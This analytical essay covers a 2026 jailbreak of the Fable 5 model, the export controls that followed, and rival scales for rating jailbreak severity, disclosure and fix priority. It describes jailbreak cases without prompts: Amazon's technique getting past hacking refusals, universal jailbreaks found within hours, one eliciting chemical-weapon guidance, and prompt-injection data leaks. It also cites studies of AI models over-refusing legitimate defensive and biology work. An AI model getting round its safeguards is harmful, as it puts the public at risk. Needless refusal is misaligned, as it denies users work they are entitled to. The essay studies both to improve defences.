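Four members of Congress, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on the comparison Anthropic had made. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer or model, whether unrestricted open-weight models also had it, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. It also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision.

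### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and that talks with Anthropic had made significant progress (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). His department had assessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, and Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The same day, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the exact severity of the flaw as still contested and proposed a standing government process for assessing jailbreaks.

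The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)).

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers could keep using other models to find the same bugs.

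Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That opinion is awkward for the department, since Amazon had bypassed the old safeguards, but it doesn't show who was right about the original flaw. Safeguards can be strong overall and still fail in one place, and the public has only Anthropic's summary of what CAISI concluded. The lifting of the controls doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic had by then changed the safeguards and made new commitments.

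The shutdown lasted 19 days, and many Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the shutdown as a natural experiment, comparing programmers who lost Fable 5 with others who used Opus 4.8 throughout.

### Rating the two disclosures

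The three criteria give the following ratings, assuming that Anthropic and Moussouris described the outputs accurately.

| Criterion | Pliny's claim | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Added capability | Close to none | Close to none for the reported outputs, uncertain for anything else the technique could unlock |
| Public embarrassment | Some, from the screenshots | Little while the report was private, extreme by 12 June |
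| Exploitability | No demonstrated effect on a system | Apparently easy to repeat, but with little demonstrated damage |

The embarrassment rating for Amazon's finding changed within about a day, although the model's outputs stayed the same. Much of the change came from the government's response, which forced Anthropic's best product offline while the company was preparing to list its shares. Because the rating depends so heavily on who hears about a failure, Anthropic couldn't have used it to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was when Amazon first reported it.

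But the officials' complaint supports using embarrassment as a reason to act quickly. Their source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If that is true, a temporary pause could have spared customers most of the 19 days, even if the jailbreak later proved trivial. Anthropic could have rated the jailbreak's severity as low and still given it high priority.

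The exploitability rating depends on whose system the rater considers. Amazon's finding exposed no customer's data and gave nobody control of Anthropic's computers, so a CVSS rater considering only Anthropic's product could give it zero. An attacker might use such output against other companies' software, but the known flaws would endanger only companies that hadn't fixed them, and the planted flaws endangered nobody. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a Fable 5 jailbreak leading to a harmful result. The finding's exploitability justified a repair but hardly an emergency shutdown.

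### Whether a failed safeguard matters when its output is harmless

Mowshowitz makes the best argument against Anthropic with an analogy to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The loss of the flowers doesn't matter, but the bear's escape does. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the failure did little harm, but an official could accept every result in it and still want to know why the safeguards failed.

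Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning in many other cases but argues that nothing went wrong in this one because the model was doing legitimate work. That goes too far, because a safeguard did fail in the ordinary sense of the term. Fable 5 had refused the researchers at first, and Anthropic itself later classed the technique as a minor jailbreak and trained a classifier to block it.

Anthropic's better reply is that the failure occurred in its safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. Suppose an airport sets its metal detector to react to belt buckles, and one buckle gets through. If the detector was only slightly too weak, it will still catch a rifle, but if the passenger found a way around it, a rifle will get through too. The buckle is harmless in both cases, so the airport has to find out why the detector missed it.

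For Fable 5, a rater needs to know whether the same technique, or a modest extension of it, would unlock the hacking help that only a Mythos-class model can give. Suppose the rater starts with a 10% chance that it would. Skilled testers then try hard to obtain such help, and would succeed nine times out of ten if the technique could unlock it. If they fail, the chance falls to:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1%

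Now suppose that the testers work mainly on easy examples, and would discover the more dangerous help only one time in five. If they don't find any, the chance falls much less:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 8.2%

The figures are invented, but Amazon's report, as Moussouris describes it, resembles the easier test. Its researchers used known and planted flaws, so their results are only weak evidence of how the technique would perform on a well-defended system with an undiscovered flaw. Running the same examples on eight other models doesn't strengthen that evidence.

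Testers can also extend a jailbreak after they find it. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before the release. That is reassuring about the safeguards in general, but a narrower jailbreak that unlocked only the most advanced hacking help would still be dangerous.

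Mowshowitz proposes an experiment to test this directly. Testers would take real, unrepaired code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit the code using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If only the person using Fable 5 succeeded, the jailbreak would have added a dangerous capability, however harmless Amazon's examples were. Repeated failures by capable testers would justify a low rating far better than the comparison Anthropic published. Judging by the UK institute's work, a first answer might have taken days, which would have been a sensible length for a pause.

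## Scales for jailbreak severity, and who applies them

Anthropic and the US government argued over Fable 5 without an agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. On 30 June 2026, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic outlined a scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Within days it published a fuller draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The draft covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, so it wouldn't rate the bank chatbot's insult or the laboratory advice.

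Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, reported that a British agency had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as the one that led to the Fable 5 controls, but readers again had no agreed scale for checking that comparison.

### The four axes of CJS

A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The sum determines which of five levels the jailbreak gets: Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4).

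| Axis | What the rater judges | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that existing tools don't offer | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
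| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using AI models. For example, a jailbreak that takes a skilled prompter three weeks to operate, but then produces break-ins at the level of a leading hacker, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

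If the jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the rater stops and records CJS-0, however famous or easy the technique is. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the rater may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something alarming in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer can't block it quickly; or it becomes much worse when combined with other jailbreaks.

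*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a database attack of a kind common tutorials teach.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. A manager who averages the levels could therefore miss an emergency, since one CJS-4 and three CJS-0s average to CJS-1.

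None of the axes measures embarrassment. Publicity can raise the discoverability score, but only because more attackers can then find the technique. A screenshot that embarrasses the developer without revealing how to repeat the jailbreak should not change the score.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell is a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking an AI model to find it at that time, and assumes that no other tool could have done so. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and valuable. A jailbreak that finds the same flaw today adds no capability, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the rating drops to CJS-0.

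This is sensible for software flaws, because a new scanner helps the software's owners as well as its attackers. Suppose 100,000 servers have a flaw that only a jailbroken model can find. Once free scanners detect the flaw, the owners repair 99,000 servers, and attackers can find the other 1,000 without the model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an advanced hacking capability may later become common in defence.

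A moving baseline is harder to justify for biology. If a rival's model starts giving good advice on growing a dangerous bacterium, nobody becomes better protected against the bacterium. A lower rating for the next model that gives the advice would reflect only the help attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's use of a fixed 2023 baseline for its higher weapons threshold is therefore compatible with a moving one for hacking. Anyone extending CJS to biology should reconsider the baseline before copying the axes.

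The moving baseline also affects what Fable 5 is allowed to do. Anthropic wants its classifiers to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but accepts it finding those that many models can. As other models improve, some forbidden requests should become allowed, and getting Fable 5 to answer them will no longer be a model failure.

As with Amazon's finding, a technique that produces one harmless output could still unlock something worse, so a rater should try the technique on flaws that ordinary scanners miss before recording CJS-0.

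### Three other scales

CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic did. "Universality" runs from a single prompt to many prompts across several subjects. "Depth" distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a long conversation or agent task. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the resulting content is and whether people could already get it. "Diffusion" covers how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.

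CJS has no separate axis for depth, which matters a great deal for hacking. Breaking into a company can take hundreds of steps, and a jailbreak that stops working after the first answer leaves the attacker to do the rest. A CJS rater could account for depth under breadth or ease, but might forget to.

CNAS wants officials to judge a jailbreak on all four of its axes and match the response to the risk. Responses range from patching the technique, through restricting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public. CNAS avoids dubious arithmetic by not adding the axes into one score, but two officials who agree on every axis could still disagree about whether to shut a model down.

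0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, uses a formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × developers + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

"Developers", "models" and "subjects" are each the fraction tested on which the jailbreak works, and "quality" is the average answer quality, from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that can't be adapted to other subjects gets zero for "subjects". In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five developers, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 0.8. The four terms contribute 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points, which add up to a score of 6.95.

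Raters using JEF don't have to estimate what attackers could do without the model, and researchers can repeat its tests, so raters would probably agree with each other more often than they do when using CVSS. But the formula has no term for the harm an answer could do, even though 0DIN's five standard tests cover illegal drugs and chemical and biological weapons as well as word-for-word text from a Harry Potter book.

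Suppose 0DIN tests 15 models from six developers. One jailbreak gets the Harry Potter text out of every model, at 90% quality, but works for nothing else:

10 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 6.7

Another gets weapons instructions of the same quality out of a single model, and also works for nothing else:

10 × (0.25 × 1/6 + 0.15 × 1/15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 3.2

On JEF, the jailbreak that reproduces a book anyone can buy scores twice as high as the one that helps with a weapon. JEF is useful for comparing how widely techniques work, which may be what a bounty programme wants to pay for, but it shouldn't be used to decide which failure is most dangerous.

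In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of the CJS axes, so developers may be converging on what to ask, but they could still mean different things by "High".

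| Scale | Added capability | Public embarrassment | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | Yes, and a zero ends the scoring | No | Partly: how easily attackers can obtain and use the technique |
| CNAS axes | Yes, under "unlocks" | No | Partly: how long the jailbreak lasts and how many people can use it |
| JEF | No: it scores the quality of answers without a baseline | No | Partly: how many models the technique works on |
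| Frontier Model Forum proposal | Yes, under capability gains | Not among the criteria Ferreira lists | Partly: how easy the jailbreak is to deploy |

"Partly" appears in every row because the listed criteria cover the attack on the safeguard but little about the system around the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer service chatbot and in an agent with access to a company's live systems. CJS would give both cases the same score unless the rater raised one of the scores. The omission is reasonable as long as CJS is a scale for what attackers gain from a model, but a company that deploys agents can't rely on it alone.

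### What can go wrong with the sum

CJS, like CVSS, does arithmetic on ranks, and nobody has measured the distances between them. But Anthropic has a better excuse for adding the numbers up. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how many attackers obtain it, how many of them make it work, how many targets it works on and how much it helps with each. These quantities multiply, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

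log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

Adding the points is legitimate if one point always multiplies the harm by the same factor, both within an axis and across axes. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which fits a constant factor within each axis, but the draft offers no evidence that the factor is the same across axes.

The choice of factor can reverse a severity ranking, as in the two invented jailbreaks below. Capability gain has a maximum score of 4, and for simplicity we assume the other axes do too.

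| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trick that helps a little with everything | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Private method for expert-level break-ins | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The public trick scores 13 points in total and the private method scores 7. If every point triples the harm, the public trick is 3⁶, or 729, times as harmful as the private method. With the same scores, if each point of capability gain multiplies the harm by ten and every other point doubles it, the private method is about twice as harmful as the public trick (80,000 against 40,960).

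The rule about raising levels partly corrects this problem. A rater who thinks 7 is too low for the private method can move it up, but nobody can move the public trick down, so the remaining errors will tend to be overestimates. This is cautious for a single jailbreak, but it could leave a team with a long list of High ratings and no way to tell which are deserved.

The rule that a zero ends the scoring prevents the worse mistake of giving a high rating to a jailbreak that helps nobody. JEF's formula has no such rule, so a technique that got useless answers from every model on every subject could score 7.0. 0DIN's quality thresholds of 70% or 80% should still keep it out of the bounty programme.

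The drawback is that the result depends heavily on whether a rater enters zero or one for added capability. Suppose two people agree that a jailbreak is public, broad and easy to use, but one thinks it adds nothing and the other thinks it adds a little. The first gets CJS-0 and the second gets a sum of 13. Such a disagreement could easily arise over Amazon's finding. Anthropic would have good grounds to enter zero, because weaker models reproduced the reported outputs. An official who suspected that the technique would unlock more could enter a higher number, and the scale offers no way to determine who is right.

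Discoverability has a different weakness. A confidential report from a trusted researcher can justify a zero, even though other people could find the technique themselves. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A jailbreak that one skilled team can find that quickly should score well above zero, even if the team tells only the developer. Raters also need to revise the score if the technique leaks, as they should revise a CVSS score when exploit code appears.

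A rater may mark down an unreliable jailbreak twice. Its capability gain is lower if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which ones. Its ease of weaponization is lower if the attacker has to keep retrying. These are separate obstacles in principle, but a rater looking at a log of 40 failed attempts could easily count the same failures under both headings.

The capability gain axis also gives most weight to help for experts. Suppose one jailbreak raises the chance of a successful ransomware attack from 0.1% to 1% for 5,000 beginners, which adds 45 successful attacks. Another raises it from 20% to 30% for 100 experts, which adds ten. The beginners' jailbreak is worse unless an expert's attack does at least 4.5 times as much damage as a beginner's. Higher scores for ease and discoverability may offset some of its lower score for capability gain, but CJS has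 no axis for the number of people who would try.

### Developers that grade their own failures

These weaknesses matter more when the person choosing the scores has an interest in the result. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often using rubrics they don't publish. One developer might give its top rating to a failure that another considers minor, and the person who reported it can't check why.

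They also argue that developers have a motive to understate severity. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testers, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Embarrassment can therefore influence a CJS rating even though none of the axes measures it. A developer that fears bad publicity could most easily lower the rating by entering zero for capability gain, since that alone ends the scoring.

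Legal liability may give companies another reason not to acknowledge reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report has less of a record to explain in court.

Developers have a motive to understate severity, but that doesn't prove they do it. Microsoft rated EchoLeak higher than the US government's database did, even though Microsoft's own reputation was at stake. Researchers also have a motive to exaggerate, because a severe finding brings more credit and sometimes more money. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, reports that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The developers may be too lenient, or FAR.AI may sometimes rate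 too harshly. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the rubric and the evidence.

Independent testers can measure some things without a developer's cooperation. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking each of four leading models. Two models' safeguards held, and the other two broke for under $300. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority for decisions. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its grades for risk assessment were C+ for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and D- for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Such grades describe a developer's general practice, so they can't settle a dispute about one jailbreak.

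### Confidentiality terms

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

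Some secrecy is necessary. If a researcher posts a working biology jailbreak before the developer can block it, anyone can use it, and the model's answers may remain dangerous long after the fix. But these risks don't justify permanently forbidding researchers to say that the jailbreak existed, how severe it was or how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

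An NDA can also leave other developers exposed. If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from four companies and reports it through one company's bounty programme, the NDA may not clearly allow the researcher to warn the other three. Attackers could then keep using the jailbreak on those companies' models after the first company fixes its own.

Anthropic's channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report without an NDA, publish the finding once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic's policy for its ordinary security bounty also supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly, so the company has experience of working with researchers who aren't bound to permanent secrecy.

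Barton-Cooper and Gleave think hacking has the more open channel because of outside pressure, since the Fable 5 shutdown gave Anthropic an urgent reason to show that it handled such reports well. The subject matter may also explain part of the difference, because a company can repair a software flaw that a jailbreak reveals, but nobody can repair the human body's vulnerability to a poison. That is a reason to protect the model's answers more strictly in biology, but not to hide the severity rating, which Anthropic could publish without releasing any prompts.

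### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

A severity scale is of little use if the developer won't accept jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have, which concentrate on conventional flaws such as access to other users' accounts.

Google says that repairing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both are partly right, because Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in about two weeks, but false alarms increased.

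Google's reason also concerns how long a repair takes, which doesn't determine how dangerous the failure is. Under CJS, the lack of a quick fix is grounds for raising a jailbreak's level. A developer that can't block a technique for six months has more need to know about it, because the developer could watch for misuse or restrict access in the meantime.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's built-in tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that it may take no action. Neither tool lets users describe a jailbreak that works across many requests. These tools may collect many reports of insulting or absurd answers, which any user can recognise, but a biologist with evidence of a serious failure needs somewhere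 to send a detailed report.

SpaceXAI tells researchers to email its safety team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the team a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper had no way to find out whether anyone had assessed the report. Staff may have acted on it without writing back, and one case can't show how the company treats other reports.

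### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start by publishing their severity rubrics in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. A developer that often overruled the experts would then damage its reputation, so fear of embarrassment would give it a reason to grade honestly.

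For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports all year, check who was submitting them and grade each one on a common scale. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time, give the developers a limited period to make repairs, and then help the researcher publish. It would also report how often jailbreaks occurred, how severe they were and how long each model took to repair.

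CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon that also developed SSVC, has played a similar role in software security since 1988. It accepts reports of vulnerabilities, coordinates repairs among the companies affected and then publishes advisories, so no company can bury a finding indefinitely. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) proposed a comparable centre for AI and a standard form for reporting flaws. They noted that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

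A clearing house would be better placed than any developer to choose a fair baseline. Two companies with equally capable models could each rate a jailbreak CJS-0 by using the other's model as the baseline. A clearing house that received both reports could rate them together and ask both companies to fix their models at the same time.

The clearing house's collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and its staff would need expertise in biology and chemistry as well as hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating developers should pay for the bounties, which could make the graders reluctant to offend them. A fixed fee for each developer, unrelated to the ratings, would reduce that risk. The clearing house would also need a rule for jailbreaks that no one can fix before the period of secrecy ends, since publishing the details on schedule would help attackers more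 than users.

CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. Those tests would address the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison with other models, which covered only the outputs in Amazon's report. Officials could also use classified knowledge of what attackers can already do. But a government may have political or commercial reasons to rate one company's failures more harshly than another's, and the Fable 5 dispute gave people grounds to suspect this. Developers would have more reason to trust the ratings if officials published the score on each axis and the baseline they used.

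Alternatively, one group could maintain the scale and others could apply it, as happens with CVSS in software security. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that people will doubt the credibility of a scale owned by AI developers, and suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP. Its author helped to found OWASP's AIVSS project and acknowledges the bias. AIVSS's founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

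Some of the infrastructure for a clearing house already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. If a company ignores jailbreak reports, a researcher who finds one in its model can now record the finding with a neutral body, but that body can't make the company fix the model.

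## Which failure to fix first

A severity rating doesn't account for how much work a fix takes. A team that always works on its most severe open failure could spend six weeks on a jailbreak while customers' mail leaks through a flaw that one engineer could fix in a few days.

### Harm averted per dollar

A developer can get a better order by comparing what each repair would achieve with what it would cost:

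priority = harm averted by the fix ÷ cost of the fix

The harm a fix averts is the harm the failure would otherwise do over a period such as a year, multiplied by the share the fix would remove. For misuse, the uplift formula gives the harm. For thefts and accidents, a rater can multiply the number of victims by the average loss. Dollars serve as a common unit for comparing these harms, and a developer that dislikes putting a dollar value on deaths still needs another way to weigh them against harms such as stolen mail.

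The burden of a fix includes staff time, the harmless requests it newly blocks, and delays to the staff's other work. A slow fix also prevents less harm, because the failure continues until the fix is ready. If the ratio of harm prevented to burden is below 1, the developer should look for a less burdensome fix.

The rule often favours a rough repair followed by a better one. Blocking a known prompt might take a day and stop 70% of the misuse, while retraining a classifier might take six weeks and stop most of the rest. Each repair has its own ratio, so the developer can make the quick one immediately and decide about the slow one separately. Anthropic plans to do this for the most severe jailbreaks, applying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

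### The safety margin

Blocked harmless requests are the hardest downside to see, and Anthropic causes some of them on purpose. Its classifiers have a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Suppose a million coding requests include 100 dangerous ones. A loose setting of the classifier stops 95 of them and blocks 5,000 harmless requests. A strict setting stops 99 and blocks 20,000. The strict setting blocks 3,750 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. If each block costs a user $1 in lost time, the strict setting is worth using when a dangerous answer does $100,000 of damage on average, but not when it does $1,000.

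A wider margin also increases the number of minor jailbreaks researchers can find, so the count of reported jailbreaks is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

Under the priority rule, the classifier that Anthropic trained after the June 2026 dispute was a doubtful fix. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags more ordinary coding work in order to stop outputs that weaker models could already produce. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, said that all users could ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic was then allowing much of what it had retrained the classifier to stop. The classifier's main benefit was probably that it helped end the export controls.

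### Measuring false alarms

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users. In a small test, seconds0 put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. Someone who uses the model to write web pages might never trigger the classifier, while a biology student might trigger it several times an hour.

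Anthropic has since cut biology-related blocks by about 85% with an update in August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks for hacking and 40% fewer for biology. Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the classifier still catches the dangerous requests. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before.

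A weaker model answers most blocked requests, but Anthropic gives no answer to some, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. One estimate of what users lose comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks. Kelly, writing on the website of the software company Waxell, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards and 60.9% with the lighter safeguards for trusted users. The public version's score was therefore about one-twelfth lower.

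Refusing more often doesn't make a model better at recognising danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, one from a more worrying organism, or one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Across 19 models given the same requests, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Each model's score is its refusal rate for the most dangerous targets minus its rate for the harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of both groups scores zero, while one that refuses 80% of the dangerous group and 5% of the harmless group scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. The score measures how well a model tells the groups apart, and a refusal was not always the right answer, because even the requests in the most dangerous group had a legitimate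 research purpose.

False alarms often harm the people a safeguard should protect. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from students who were defending live computer systems in an American college competition. Models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8% against 11.6%). These models are long out of date, but defenders still have to use the same vocabulary as attackers.

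A developer can estimate how much a fix would hinder legitimate users before releasing it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each kind of hacking request partly by how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users make it. Blocking a request that honest programmers make every day needs a much larger benefit to justify it than blocking one they make once a year.

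Independent testers have begun to count both kinds of error. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, which is reasonable because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

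### Five invented failures

Suppose a developer has five open failures. All the figures are invented, including the assumption that each newly blocked harmless request costs a user $1.

- An agent leaks customers' files through a prompt injection. It would affect 200 companies a year, at $100,000 each.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks hacking help. It would raise the chance of a successful attack by one percentage point for 5,000 people, and each success does $2 million of damage.
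- A narrow biology jailbreak helps 20 trained people, raising each one's chance of causing a $10 billion disaster by 0.02 percentage points.
- A chatbot's insult has gone viral. The same fault would insult 2,000 customers a year, and each insult does $10 of harm.
- The model gives out a poison recipe that is easy to find online. It would raise the chance of a successful poisoning by 0.01 percentage points for 1,000 people, at $1 million each.

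| Failure | Harm in a year without a fix | Share the fix removes | Staff time and delay | Harmless requests newly blocked | Harm averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak through an agent | $20 million | 90% | $500,000 | 100,000 | 30 |
| Universal jailbreak | $100 million | 60% | $2 million | 4 million | 10 |
| Narrow gain for experts | $40 million | 50% | $500,000 | 4.5 million | 4 |
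| Viral insult | $20,000 | 90% | $5,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Known recipe | $100,000 | 80% | $50,000 | 450,000 | 0.16 |

Fixing the leak prevents $18 million of harm and costs $600,000, a ratio of 30. The ratio for the recipe is below 1 because the fix would block many chemistry students to hide something that is already public.

The ranking by embarrassment is based on assumed losses to the developer: $5 million from the insult, $3 million from the universal jailbreak, $2 million from the leak, $1 million from the recipe and $100,000 from the expert jailbreak, which nobody has heard of. The ranking by added capability counts only what the model adds for its own user, so the leak and the insult score zero.

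| Failure | Added capability | Public embarrassment | Exploitability | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak through an agent | 4th equal | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Universal jailbreak | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Narrow gain for experts | 2nd | 5th | 3rd equal | 3rd |
| Viral insult | 4th equal | 1st | 3rd equal | 4th |
| Known recipe | 3rd | 4th | 3rd equal | 5th |

Each criterion puts a different failure first. The leak comes first under both exploitability and the rule, but under the rule only because it is cheap to fix. If fixing it cost $6 million, its ratio would be 3 and the universal jailbreak would come first.

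The order matters only when the repairs need the same people, and even then it may matter little. Suppose one team would need a week to fix the leak and four weeks to fix the universal jailbreak. If it starts with the leak, the jailbreak causes about $1.15 million of harm during the extra week. If it starts with the jailbreak, the leak causes about $1.38 million during the extra four weeks. The team should start with the leak, but the difference is only about $230,000, and delaying both repairs for two days to discuss the order could cost more.

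### Assumptions that change the order

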